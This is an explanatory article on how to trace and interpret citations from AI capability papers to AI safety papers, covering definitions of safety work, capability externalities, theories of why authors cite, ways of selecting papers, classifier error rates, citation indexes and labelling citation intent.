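# Citation analysis of AI safety papers cited by capability research

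## What a citation from a capability paper to a safety paper can show

Citation analysis is the study of references between scholarly works. It became practical on a large scale in the 1960s, when Eugene Garfield published the Science Citation Index, a searchable record of which papers cite which across many fields of science. Universities and funders now use citation counts to help judge papers, researchers and institutions. In artificial intelligence (AI), some researchers try to make systems safe, others try to make them more powerful, and the two groups read each other's work. When a capability paper cites a safety paper, the citation is public evidence of contact between the two groups, and an analyst can examine what, if anything, the capability researchers took from the safety work.

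### Safety papers, capability papers and externalities

Here, a safety paper is one whose main stated aim, under the analyst's declared rule, is to make AI systems safer, better aligned with what people intend, better understood or better overseen. A capability paper is one whose main stated aim is to make AI systems perform better, more cheaply or on more tasks. A paper on anomaly detection is a clear example of safety work because it offers a way for a model to flag inputs unlike anything in its training data, so that a person or a backup system can step in. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), by Mark Chen and colleagues, is a clear example of capability work because it presents a model trained to write programs and reports how many programming problems the model solves.

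Capability and safety papers also need different kinds of evidence. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, usually on average, while alignment research has to give evidence about what nobody can make the system do, in the worst case and under attack.

In practice, the line between safety and capability research is hard to draw. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, then checked how closely various safety benchmarks followed that score. MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers use to measure alignment with human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with it, higher than the 67.5% average correlation among ordinary capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues conclude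 that AI safety research should mean research on goals that are empirically separable from general capability. That definition may well be right for someone choosing what to work on, but it would be a bad one for tracing citations, because it would exclude safety papers whose methods made models better in general, and those are the papers an analyst most wants to follow. Defining safety papers by their stated aim keeps them in, but requires taking authors at their word.

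People usually trace these citations because they are concerned about capability externalities, which are advances in general AI capability that result from safety research. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) illustrates the idea with a researcher trying to improve an existing model's safety score. The researcher might produce a model that is safer but otherwise no more capable, or one that is both safer and more capable. The externality is the gain in capability in the second case. Training on human preferences is one of the paper's examples, since users prefer smarter models and training a model to please them tends to make it smarter. Truthfulness is another, because it combines accuracy, which is a capability, with honesty and calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right).

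Hendrycks and Mazeika ask safety researchers to measure the externality directly, by running their method and checking whether scores on general tests, such as image recognition accuracy, also rise. This shows how a method affects the models its inventors try it on, but not what happens when someone else picks up the idea years later and uses it in a way the inventors never considered. Citations are the obvious public record of that kind of borrowing, and they are easy to collect.

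Readers who agree on every fact about a citation can still disagree about whether such borrowing is bad. Hendrycks and Mazeika hold that greater capability can help or harm safety, and they advise safety researchers to avoid producing it as a side effect. The essay *alignment can be the clean energy of ai* argues instead that safety techniques that also improve performance will spread because competition rewards them, much as solar power spread once it became cheap.

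### Three quantities that go by the name of influence

Saying that a safety paper "influenced" capability research could mean that capability papers often cite it, that they depend on it, or that capability research would have gone differently without it. Evidence for one of these claims can provide almost no support for another.

Citation frequency is the easiest measure to get, but Bornmann and Leibel (2025) point out in *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* that "citation" covers both the entry in the reference list and the statement in the text. A safety paper listed once may be mentioned in one sentence or in a dozen.

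Dependence concerns how the citing authors used the cited work. Bornmann and Leibel call the underlying process knowledge flow, in which authors build insights from another publication, such as a method or a finding, into their own. Dependence ranges from cases where the capability paper's main method or result would be missing, or materially different, without the safety paper to cases where the authors could delete the citation without needing to change anything else.

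Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the safety paper never appeared. It can be expressed as a length of time. If a capability result appeared at time *t*₁ but would have appeared at time *t*₀ without the safety paper, the safety paper brought it forward by *t*₀ − *t*₁. Bornmann and Leibel deliberately set this question aside. They consider a citation accurate if the citing authors used the work, whether or not it was the first or most important contribution on its topic.

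An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose a safety paper introduces a score for spotting unfamiliar inputs, and 200 capability papers cite it over three years. Of these, 188 cite it in the introduction, among several references for the remark that deployed models encounter unexpected data. Nine more compute the score and report it in an appendix. The remaining three use it to remove bad examples from their training data, and that step accounts for their entire improvement in accuracy. The citation frequency is 200, but only three papers depend heavily on the work. Now suppose that a team working on credit card fraud, with no interest in AI safety, published an equivalent score five months later. Without the safety paper, the three capability papers would probably have been delayed by about five months and cited the fraud team instead.

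If there were no fraud team, and nobody else came up with such a score for four years, the safety paper's counterfactual influence would be far larger, yet all 200 citing papers could read exactly the same. An analyst can't detect the difference by reading them, and has to look at rival groups, unpublished work, and how close the field already was to developing the score itself.

Historians and sociologists of science have long argued over whether a useful idea would have appeared soon without the work that introduced it. In his foreword to Garfield's *Citation Indexing*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton treats independent multiple discovery, in which separate researchers reach equivalent results, as a regular feature of science. That is a reason to suspect that many useful ideas would have appeared soon anyway. But a case in the book's preface suggests that an idea can circulate for years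 before anyone makes it work. People sometimes asked Garfield whether somebody else would have built the Science Citation Index if he had not. In reply, he cites Merton, who had used the index to illustrate how hard it is to get from a general idea to a specific invention, and had identified several gaps that someone first had to fill.

A paper can also depend on earlier work without citing it. Merton called one form of this "obliteration by incorporation", in which a method or finding becomes so familiar that its users stop naming the source. If the score in the invented case became a default setting in a popular software library, hundreds of later papers might rely on it while citations to the original fell away. Garfield and two colleagues replied that such work has usually been highly cited in the past, so the loss may matter less to an analyst whose records go back far enough. But *Citation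 Analysis*, Nicolaisen's review of theories of citing, describes how Michael and Barbara MacRoberts read 15 papers on the history of genetics and worked out which earlier work had shaped them. They judged that the papers needed at least 719 references to cover those influences, but found only 216.

### Two accounts of why authors cite

How much a count reveals about dependence turns on why people cite in the first place. There are two classic answers.

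The normative account of citation goes back to Merton. In "The Matthew Effect in Science, II" (1988), he argues that scientists securely own a discovery only once they have published it and given it away. In return they receive recognition, usually through citations from people who used the work. Each reference is a "pellet of peer recognition" that acknowledges an intellectual debt, and omitting it can amount to plagiarism. Merton thought that training and peer review keep most authors to this norm. He acknowledged that a reference can serve to display learning, but he regarded that as an abuse that leaves the core function of citation intact.

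Nicolaisen shows how much of citation analysis rests on the normative account. L. C. Smith's 1981 list of the field's working assumptions begins with the assumption that citing a document implies using it and ends with the assumption that all citations are equal. Bornmann and Leibel make much the same complaint four decades later. Evaluators who count citations assume the normative account, mostly without saying so.

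In the social constructivist account, authors cite to persuade their readers. The sociologist Nigel Gilbert argued in "Referencing as Persuasion" (1977) that they pick papers their audience already regards as important and correct, and may cite a respected paper for its prestige even when it has little to do with their topic. In *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?*, Bao and Teplitskiy (2023) call such citations rhetorical, and call those that record a real influence substantive. They describe a paper's rhetorical value as tending to rise with its citation count and its authors' standing. This value also depends on who is citing the paper, since a paper that supports one side of a controversy is of little use to the other. Authors add some rhetorical citations because reviewers demand them.

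Neither Merton nor Gilbert was writing about AI, so what their accounts predict for a capability paper has to come by inference.

If Merton is right, capability researchers cite a safety paper because they took something from it. The citation should therefore appear where they describe using it, in the account of the method, the training or the experiments. They should cite the paper they actually used, even if it is little known, and it should make no difference whether its authors are famous or belong to another research community. They should rarely use work without citing it, so a safety paper with no citations from capability papers has probably contributed little to capability.

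If Gilbert is right, authors choose citations partly to persuade reviewers, and they will cite safety work where it helps them do that. In a capability paper, that is likely to be the introduction, the discussion of limitations or a statement on wider impact, where mentioning known risks makes the authors look informed and responsible. The same few famous safety papers should recur across capability papers that have little else in common, sometimes with a loose description of their findings. Authors may leave out a safety paper that did influence them if citing it would make their method look less original. Authors in this field can also be tempted into what Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing", which means passing off capability gains as progress on safety, and citing a few safety papers would be an easy way to start.

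Much evidence fits both Merton's account and Gilbert's. A citation in the methods section to a very famous safety paper could acknowledge a debt, appeal to authority, or do both. Showing that the most cited safety papers are also good ones doesn't help distinguish the accounts. In a simulation by Bao and Teplitskiy, authors first cited what influenced them and then filled up their reference lists with papers that suited their story, and citations tracked quality more closely with this rhetorical citing than without it. Cases where a safety paper's fame doesn't match its role in the research are more informative. Gilbert's account has trouble explaining a citation to an obscure paper that is central to a method. A celebrated paper that is widely cited in introductions but never in methods sections fits Merton's account poorly.

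Bornmann and Leibel distinguish noise, the variation in what different authors choose to cite, from bias, a tendency that many authors share. Counting citations over thousands of papers reduces the effect of noise but not of bias. This limits the defence of citation counts that Nicolaisen calls the standard account, which concedes that individual reference lists may be unreliable but holds that their quirks cancel out in large samples, so the totals still indicate influence. A habit of opening capability papers with a reference to some well-known safety paper would be a bias, and counting more papers would not make the total a better measure of how much they depend on it.

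Acquaintance could also skew citations. *Citation proximus* (2025) found that in American economics, close collaboration ties predict who cites whom better than anything else, including similarity of topic. Where safety and capability researchers work at the same company, some citations between them may reflect little more than acquaintance.

Few scholars now treat the two accounts as exclusive. *The changing role of cited papers over time* (2025) describes them as distinct but complementary. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (Tahamtan and Bornmann, 2019), which reviews surveys of authors and studies of citing texts, concludes that people cite for very different reasons and that only a small percentage of citations are influential. The same author can cite one paper to credit its influence and another to please a reviewer, so each citation should be classified separately.

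The analyst first states a rule for sorting papers and collects a set of citations. The next steps are to classify the purpose of each citation, separate those the citing paper depends on from those made by convention, and measure how long capability papers took to cite the safety work. The analyst can then check the results against large measured cases and close readings of particular citation chains. These checks should come before asking how far the counts reflect influence and auditing a single paper's citations from start to finish.

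## Choosing the papers and collecting their citations

An analyst needs a set of safety papers to trace and a set of capability papers that might cite them. Nobody keeps an authoritative list of either. AI safety has no journal of record and no single category in the main research repositories, so the researchers who have measured the field each drew up their own list, and the lists differ widely.

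### Four ways to find safety papers

Citation links can define the set of papers to study. Toner and Acharya (2022) did this in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, using the Map of Science, a tool from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that groups papers into clusters by their citations to one another. They started with keywords for three kinds of safety work: robustness (keeping a system reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) and reward learning (having a system learn its goal from people instead of specifying it directly). In 42 clusters, at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. Toner and Acharya read 20 to 30 titles from each and kept 13 clusters. They then sampled titles and abstracts at random and dropped any cluster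 where less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant, which left eight clusters with 15,197 papers.

Clusters include relevant papers that contain none of the expected keywords, but they also include irrelevant ones. Toner and Acharya's estimates for each cluster imply that about 12,500 of the 15,197 papers were relevant. These estimates are rough. For example, the relevant share of the cluster on learning from human feedback and demonstrations is 81% in the main text and 56% in the appendix.

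Papers missing from the eight clusters are a bigger problem for tracing citations. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a well-known list of technical research problems, is in none of them. Toner and Acharya separately described the cluster that contains it, which also includes popular books such as Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. They also warn that some reward-learning papers may be in clusters on ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

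Selecting safety papers by their cluster on the CSET map is circular. A safety paper that capability researchers cite heavily has strong links to capability papers, so the map will tend to place it among them, and the analyst will then discard it with the rest of the cluster. The resulting set probably understates how much capability research cites safety papers. It is also hard to reproduce, because CSET updated the map before the study came out and the eight clusters no longer existed in their earlier form.

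A topic classifier largely avoids the circularity. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project that tracks research trends, built one. CSET staff first labelled articles using a written definition of safety research, which was roughly work focused on making AI systems do their job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. ETO then wrote simple rules based on keywords and other clues, such as publication year, and kept those that correctly labelled at least 74% of the articles they picked out. It used these rules to label a larger set of articles, trained the classifier on that set, and then used it to sort all the English-language AI articles in its database.

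ETO's definition is deliberately broad, including explainability, bias, human-computer interaction and testing in deployment. But it normally excludes research agendas and is less likely to include articles whose main evidence of value is benchmark gains. It may therefore miss some of the safety papers that produced capability externalities. Comparisons between years also call for caution because ETO uses publication year as a clue when classifying papers.

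A language model can instead read every title and abstract and classify each paper by its main purpose. DeepSeek V4 Flash, used this way, labelled 2,328 papers as AI safety, or 4.2% of the 55,794 accepted at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to 2026. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, ran a two-stage version on 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. In the first stage, a model kept the 3,172 papers that might be about safety. In the second, a model classified safety as a side note, a goal equal to others, or the main goal of each paper. Removing the papers where safety was a side note left 2,182, or 3.1% of the total.

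Language models can tell whether "alignment" refers to human values or to lining up two images, but how they classify papers depends heavily on the definition in the prompt. Silva used a strict definition of safety, centred on misalignment, misuse and loss of control of highly capable systems, and put general work on reliability in a separate class. Roytburg and Miller (2025) used a broader one in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched 102,329 conference papers for safety and ethics keywords, then had a language model check the 11,831 that matched. Silva looked up 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, and only 27.3% of them met the strict definition. Another 31.0% were classed as reliability and 32.1% as general machine learning.

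Under Silva's prompt, interpretability papers also count as safety papers if they offer general insight into how models work, even if they study toy models. These papers make up 34.9% of Silva's safety set, and some of their authors may not have had a safety aim. An analyst who defines safety papers by their stated aim would need to recheck them.

Conference proceedings also cover some parts of the field poorly. Only nine of the 2,328 safety papers that DeepSeek V4 Flash found were about control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to. Five were about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the behaviour. Much safety research appears only as preprints, workshop papers, company reports or blog posts.

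People who know the field can list safety work by hand. The Shallow Reviews, which survey technical AI safety research each year, include blog posts as well as papers. Of 521 entries taken from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions, 409 had a match in citation data from August 2026. The citation counts of the other 112 are unknown, and entering them as zeros would make informally published work look ignored.

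### Why authors and laboratories are poor guides

Hand-made lists of papers tend to reflect whom their compilers know. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* covers research on the safety of transformative AI. Its compilers found papers mainly by asking safety organisations what they had published and by following the references in review articles. A commenter noticed that the database included AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust, but left out a paper on common image corruptions that had the same first author, came out in the same year and had four times as many citations. The commenter thought the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind.

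One of the compilers replied that both papers were borderline, because such work would probably have appeared even if nobody had been worried about transformative AI. The compilers had donors in mind, and this may be a sensible test for deciding what to fund. But it is a bad test for citation analysis, because it builds a judgement about counterfactual influence into the list before anyone has looked at the citations.

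Ren and colleagues describe the opposite error, which they call "safety by association". People often treat work from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety work by default, even when it would look like ordinary capability research with a different framing and author list. If the analyst includes such papers in the safety set, citations to them from capability papers will show only that capability research cites other capability research.

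Selecting papers by laboratory would also miss most of the field. Only about 600 of the roughly 2,300 conference safety papers with retrievable full text had a confirmed tie to a known safety organisation or funder. That count probably omits about a tenth of the affiliations, but most of the papers would still lack such a tie if these were included.

### Papers with two aims

Some papers are hard to classify even after careful reading. Toner and Acharya had this trouble with disentanglement research, which tries to make a model's internal representations correspond to real-world concepts. Disentangled models are generally easier to interpret, but interpretability is often not the main reason for the research. Similarly, much of the reward-learning work they found seemed aimed at making robots more responsive to individual users. Forcing such papers into one class or the other hides some of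 the most interesting cases.

Adding a third class, dual-purpose, solves much of this. An analyst can adapt Silva's three-point scale to sort the papers. A paper is a safety paper if safety is its main goal, dual-purpose if its abstract or introduction gives safety and capability aims roughly equal weight, and neither if it mentions safety only as a side note. The analyst should write this rule down before looking at any citation counts, because it is tempting to classify a borderline paper as a safety paper once you know it is heavily cited.

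The analyst should then calculate every result twice. Under a strict rule, only papers with safety as their main aim count. Under a loose rule, dual-purpose papers and general work on robustness and reliability count too. Some findings will hold under both rules. In Silva's data, for example, safety's share of accepted papers grew in much the same way with or without the side notes that the second stage removed, although the share was lower without them. If capability papers often cite safety work only under the loose rule, the finding is about dual-purpose and reliability papers, and the analyst should report it that way.

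Labels are least reliable along this border. When a second model repeated Silva's judgement of how central safety was, the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper in 85% of cases. But most papers passed, so much of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect, was only 0.46. On the cruder first-stage question of whether a paper might be about safety or ethics, kappa was 0.89. So it makes sense for people to read the possible dual-purpose papers themselves, especially those with many citations.

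The capability set needs its own rule, because much of the work outside the safety set does not aim to make AI systems more capable. Silva's leftover class, general machine learning, includes learning theory, scientific applications and studies of language. To save effort, the analyst can collect every paper that cites the safety set and classify only those. This is enough for reading individual citations, but not for calculating how common they are.

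### False positives when safety papers are rare

Even an accurate classifier produces a list with many false positives when the target category is rare. Suppose 420 of 10,000 papers (4.2%) are safety papers, and a classifier correctly labels 90% of them (its sensitivity) and 98% of the rest (its specificity). It labels 378 of the safety papers correctly, but it also labels about 192 of the other 9,580 papers as safety. Of the roughly 570 papers on the resulting list, only 66% are safety papers.

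In general, if *p* is the true share of safety papers, the proportion of labelled papers that are correct is

precision = (*p* × sensitivity) ÷ [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)].

This calculation is a little generous because the 4.2% came from a language model's labels, which presumably include errors too. If a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity labelled 4.2% of papers as safety, the true share would be (0.042 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 2.5%, and only about 54% of the papers labelled as safety would be correct. Nobody has published the sensitivity and specificity of DeepSeek V4 Flash on those 55,794 papers, so the real proportion of correct safety labels could be much higher or lower.

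Precision also changes from year to year because safety papers used to be much rarer. The language model labelled 0.3% of the accepted papers as safety in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026. If those were the true shares, the classifier in the example would be right about only one in eight of the papers it labelled as safety in 2019, but about four in five in 2026. The 2019 "safety set" would consist mostly of ordinary machine learning papers, which other ordinary papers often cite. An analyst could easily mistake the change in precision for a fall in capability researchers' interest in safety work.

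Missing safety papers also distorts the results. The classifier in the example leaves 42 safety papers in the other group of 9,430. They make up less than half a percent of that group, but safety papers cite each other a lot. Suppose the analyst treats the whole group as capability papers, and every paper has 30 references. If 40% of the references in the 42 safety papers go to safety work, against 0.5% in the rest, those 42 papers supply about 500 of the group's roughly 1,900 references to safety papers. More than a quarter of the apparent uptake would come from safety researchers citing one another.

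A second check on the labelled papers helps, and Silva used one, as did Roytburg and Miller. Roytburg and Miller tested their keyword search on 75 safety papers, 75 ethics papers and 75 unrelated ones. It found 90.67% of the safety papers but had a false-positive rate of 41.3% for safety, so they added a language model. The test overstated the problem, because only 11.6% of their full corpus matched any safety or ethics keyword, and the false-positive rate there can't have been that high. Error rates from a small, artificially balanced test may not carry over to a real collection of papers.

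When time is limited, it is best to check a random sample of the labelled papers, then every labelled paper with enough citations to affect the result. Missed safety papers are harder to find because a random sample of 200 rejected papers from the example would contain, on average, less than one. Sampling from rejected papers that contain a safety keyword or cite several known safety papers will find more.

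### Building the citation list

With the safety papers chosen, the analyst has to find what cites them. Three free indexes are the obvious places to look:

| Index | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scholar | Supplies the sentences around many citations, in a form that programs can download | Lacks those sentences when it can't read the citing paper's full text |
| OpenAlex | Offers its whole database as an open download, which suits field-wide counts | Doesn't supply the text around a citation |
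| Google Scholar | Often finds the most citing documents, including theses and reports | Has no official bulk download and limits how many results a search shows |

Semantic Scholar is the best starting point for a single paper because it provides the citing sentences, which the analyst will need to judge why authors cited it. OpenAlex is better for comparing whole fields. According to ETO's *Documentation* for its OpenAlex overlay, ETO has also released its AI safety labels for works in OpenAlex, so an analyst can combine those labels with open citation data. Google Scholar works best as a check on the other two.

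No single index is complete. CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* uses a collection of over 260 million publications, which CSET built by combining six databases, including Web of Science, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. Even basic information can be missing. Roytburg and Miller searched Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and OpenReview, a site that hosts conference submissions, for abstracts of papers from seven conferences, but still had none for about 5% of the NeurIPS papers.

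The overlap between two indexes gives a rough estimate of how many citing papers both have missed. Suppose Semantic Scholar lists 300 papers that cite a safety paper, OpenAlex lists 240, and 200 appear in both, for a combined list of 340. If the two indexes found papers independently, the total would be about 300 × 240 ÷ 200, or 360, so about 20 would be missing from both. The real number is probably higher because indexes draw on many of the same publishers and repositories, so a paper missing from one is more likely to be missing from the other.

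#### Versions of the same paper

A typical AI paper appears first as a preprint and months later in a conference's proceedings. An index may treat these as two papers and count their citations separately. Suppose 120 papers cite the preprint and 80 cite the conference version, with 50 listed under both. Adding the totals gives 200, but only 150 distinct papers cite the work. Some of those 150 may also be versions of the same paper, so the analyst needs to merge duplicates among both the cited and the citing papers.

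In a citation study, it's better to keep every version of a paper under one record, combine their lists of citing papers and use the date of the earliest version. Roytburg and Miller left preprints out, partly to avoid counting papers twice, which was reasonable for a study of who writes papers with whom. In a citation study, leaving them out would lose citations to the preprint and make the safety paper look newer than it is.

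Matching papers by identifier is safest because titles can change. Among the papers labelled as safety at the 2026 conferences, 45 ICML papers changed their titles so much between submission and publication that a search for the full text failed. When identifiers are missing, the analyst can compare authors, abstracts and dates, then check doubtful matches by eye.

#### Blog posts and company reports

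Citation indexes are worst at covering work that never appeared as a conventional paper, which includes a lot of safety research. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* counts 92 technical safety papers from 2019 and 82 from 2020. With blog posts and other web content included, the total rose between those years, although the database describes its collection of posts as haphazard.

The analyst can find citations to a post by searching the full text of capability papers for the post's title and web address. Authors sometimes put links in footnotes, which a search of reference lists would miss. If the post later became a paper, the post and the paper belong under one record.

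Citation indexes can miss company reports, both as cited safety papers and as citing capability papers. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six universities, combining OpenAlex with papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own websites. An analyst of capability research should do something similar, because a report on a major model may draw on safety work without appearing in a journal or at a conference. The analysis will still miss company research that is never made public and any use of safety work that isn't cited.

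#### Self-citations

A self-citation usually means a citation between two papers that share an author. Counting self-citations separately is better than deleting them, which would lose useful evidence. If a researcher develops a method for safety and later uses it to make a model more capable, safety work has contributed to capability work, even though the citation doesn't show that anyone else adopted the idea.

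Some company reports list hundreds of authors, so one shared name may mean very little. The analyst can record how many authors the citing and cited papers share and whether both come from the same laboratory, then give the citation total with and without each kind of overlap.

### Measuring who does the citing

Using a published average might be easier than choosing papers and collecting their citations. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that safety articles from 2017 to 2022 averaged 33 citations, against 16 for AI articles overall. For 2018 to 2023, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gives averages of 28 and 16. Data for 2019 to 2024 show the same pattern within countries. On ETO's *AI safety* page, safety articles with a US-affiliated author average 48.1 citations, compared with ETO's average of 33.9 for all US-affiliated AI articles. The corresponding figures for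 China are 35.5 and 22.3.

Safety articles get cited more than the average AI article, at least under ETO's broad definition, but the average doesn't show who cites them. An average of 33 citations could consist of 28 from other safety papers and five from capability papers, or the reverse. Growth in safety research alone could produce the first pattern. ETO estimates that the field grew 315% between 2017 and 2022, so older safety articles had a rapidly growing number of newer ones to cite them.

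Citations are also spread unevenly, which the averages don't show. Among US-affiliated safety articles from 2019 to 2024, 1,643 of the 11,829 were in the most-cited tenth for their year. They averaged 235.3 citations, so about 14% of the articles received roughly two-thirds of all the citations. Whether capability researchers cite safety work may depend largely on whether they cite a few famous papers.

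A better measure starts from the capability papers' reference lists and asks whether safety papers appear there more or less often than their numbers would suggest. This is the observed-to-expected ratio:

observed-to-expected ratio = (*s* ÷ *r*) ÷ (*S* ÷ *N*)

The analyst first chooses a pool of papers that the capability papers could have cited. In the formula, *N* is the number of papers in the pool and *S* is the number of those that are safety papers. The capability papers make *r* references to papers in the pool, and *s* of those go to safety papers. A ratio of 1 means the capability papers cite safety papers in proportion to their share of the pool, and a ratio of 0.5 means they cite them half as often.

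As an example, the pool could be the 31,566 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2024. The language model labelled 585 of them, or 1.85%, as safety. If a group of capability papers from 2025 made 20,000 references to papers in the pool, and 250 of those (1.25%) were to safety papers, the ratio would be 1.25 ÷ 1.85, or about 0.67. Capability researchers would then seem to cite safety papers a third less than expected from their share of the pool.

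However, nearly two-thirds of the safety papers in the pool date from 2024, and the capability papers may mostly cite older work. To allow for this, the analyst can calculate the expected number separately for each year. The numbers of papers in this table are the real ones, and the references are invented:

| Year | Papers accepted | Labelled safety | References to that year's papers | Expected references to safety papers |
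|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 4,000 | 13 |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 4,000 | 28 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 4,000 | 27 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 3,000 | 29 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 3,000 | 46 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 2,000 | 83 |
| Total | 31,566 | 585 | 20,000 | 226 |

The expected number of citations falls from about 371 to 226, so the ratio rises from 0.67 to 1.11 (250 ÷ 226). With the same citations, capability researchers now seem to cite safety papers slightly more than expected. The second ratio is more reliable because a paper from 2024 has had far less time to be cited than one from 2019.

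Calculating the ratio requires the complete reference lists of the capability papers, so a list of the papers citing safety work isn't enough. Researchers have built a full citation graph for language-processing papers, and OpenAlex is a practical source for other fields.

Mislabelled papers move the ratio towards 1. If capability papers cite true safety papers at a ratio of 0.4, but a third of the labelled set is ordinary papers cited at about the normal rate, the measured ratio will be about 0.6. A few famous papers can distort it even more. If 200 of the 250 safety references in the example went to two papers, the remaining 583 papers would share the other 50, and excluding those two would lower the ratio from 1.11 to about 0.22.

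## Classifying why a paper is cited

The observed-to-expected ratio gives the same weight to a passing mention in an introduction as to a citation of the method a paper builds on. To tell them apart, the analyst has to read the citation context (the sentence containing the citation and those around it) and judge the citation's intent, or its purpose in the citing paper. Researchers have sorted citations this way by hand since the 1970s. Language models can now do it for more than a million citations at a time, but they make enough mistakes to distort the totals.

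### From mentions to one label per pair of papers

The first step is to find every mention of the safety paper in the citing paper's text, because authors can cite the same work several times for different purposes (Iqbal, Hassan and colleagues, 2020, *A Decade of In-text Citation Analysis based on Natural Language Processing*).

Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, carried out the whole procedure on a large scale to find out how many scientific papers use foundation models (large pretrained AI systems that people adapt to many tasks) and how many only cite them. They collected 1,432,152 in-text citations from 522,248 papers, taking most of the text from Semantic Scholar and converting other papers from PDF. At first, 62% of the open-access papers seemed to lack the reference data they needed, because a bug in Semantic Scholar's interface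 sporadically dropped results when a program requested 200 or more papers at once. When papers seem to contain no mentions, it's worth opening a few to check.

Searching only for citations also misses some uses. If a paper cites a model once in passing and later uses it without repeating the citation, Trišović and colleagues' method records only the passing mention. An analyst tracing a single safety paper can catch many such cases by also searching for the name of that paper's method or dataset.

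The second step is to decide how much surrounding text to keep. A citing sentence often contains several references, and part of it may be unrelated to the one being classified, so the analyst should mark the relevant citation before a person or model classifies the passage. Trišović and colleagues tested many classification methods, including older models built for this task, a rule that treated every citation in an introduction as background, and GPT-4 models that read the entire paper. They got the best results by giving GPT-4.1-mini three sentences of context and no worked examples. Language models have improved a lot since then, so having them read the whole paper may now work better. An analyst with a few hundred citations can easily try both.

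Next, a person or a model labels each mention, and the analyst combines the labels into one for each pair of citing and cited papers. Trişović and colleagues used three labels: background, use of a model as it is, and customization, which means training the model further. Each paper received the strongest label given to any of its mentions. Suppose a capability paper mentions a safety paper twice in its introduction, once when comparing results, and once in its methods section, where it uses the safety paper's technique. Under this rule the pair counts as a use, which makes sense because the capability paper used the technique regardless of the three passing mentions. The analyst should also keep the separate labels, since a pair with one "use" label among twelve mentions is more likely to be misclassified than a pair with five "use" labels.

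### Three label schemes

In 1965 Garfield listed 15 reasons for citing a paper, from paying tribute to disputing other people's claims to have been first. Later schemes are shorter. Daryl Chubin and Soumyo Moitra published one with six labels in 1975 and applied it to physics papers. Two newer schemes come with hand-labelled citations that researchers use to train and test classifiers. ACL-ARC, from David Jurgens and colleagues, has about 2,000 citations from papers on language processing. SciCite, from Arman Cohan and colleagues, has about 11,000 from several fields.

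To compare them, suppose the invented safety paper from earlier, which introduced a score for spotting unfamiliar inputs, is by Ito and colleagues. A capability paper on image recognition cites it in this sentence: "Before training, we discard the tenth of our images with the highest unfamiliarity scores (Ito et al., 2021)."

| Scheme | Labels | Label for the invented sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chubin and Moitra | Essential (basic or subsidiary), supplementary (additional information or perfunctory), negational (partial or total) | Essential-subsidiary, or essential-basic if the paper's findings depend on the filtering |
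| ACL-ARC | Background, motivation, uses, extends, compares or contrasts, future | Uses |
| SciCite | Background information, method, results comparison | Method |

Chubin and Moitra's scheme comes closest to measuring dependence. *Scaling In, Not Up?* (Simons, 2026) quotes their definitions. A paper's essential-basic references are those "on which its findings depend", while its essential-subsidiary references supply a tool or result that the research needs but that isn't directly connected to its subject. Supplementary references either offer an independent observation that the authors agree with or are mentioned without comment. Negational references are to work that the authors consider partly or completely wrong. However, nobody can reliably apply the first two labels from a single sentence. To choose between them for the invented sentence, the analyst would have to know how much of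 the improvement in accuracy came from discarding those images.

The citing sentence is easy to label under ACL-ARC and SciCite, but the label is less informative. SciCite's "method" label covers any use of a method, tool, approach or dataset, so it doesn't distinguish building a system around a safety technique from testing a finished system on a safety dataset. SciCite also has no label for work that inspired the citing paper, so such work would usually be labelled "background information". ACL-ARC is better for following safety ideas into capability research because it separates "uses" from "extends" and includes "motivation".

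A fourth scheme, modelled on the citation service scite, labels citations as supporting, contrasting or mentioning. It suits studies of scientific disagreement but is a poor fit here, because capability researchers can agree with a safety paper's warning without using anything from the paper.

### How accurately machines assign the labels

Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?*, tested twelve openly available language models on the ACL-ARC and SciCite datasets. They gave each model a citing sentence with the relevant citation marked, along with zero, one, five or ten examples of each label, and asked it to label the citation. The best model was Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, which they then fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled citations.

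The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity into one number, with 100 as the maximum:

| Classifier | SciCite | ACL-ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompted model | 78.4 | 64.9 |
| Same model after fine-tuning | 86.8 | 68.5 |
| Best earlier specialised classifier | 89.5 | 76.5 |

The prompted score on ACL-ARC may be slightly too high, because the model scores no more than 61.7 in a later comparison in the same paper. With either score, models do worse on the scheme that is more useful for tracing influence, because it has six labels and far fewer labelled examples to learn from.

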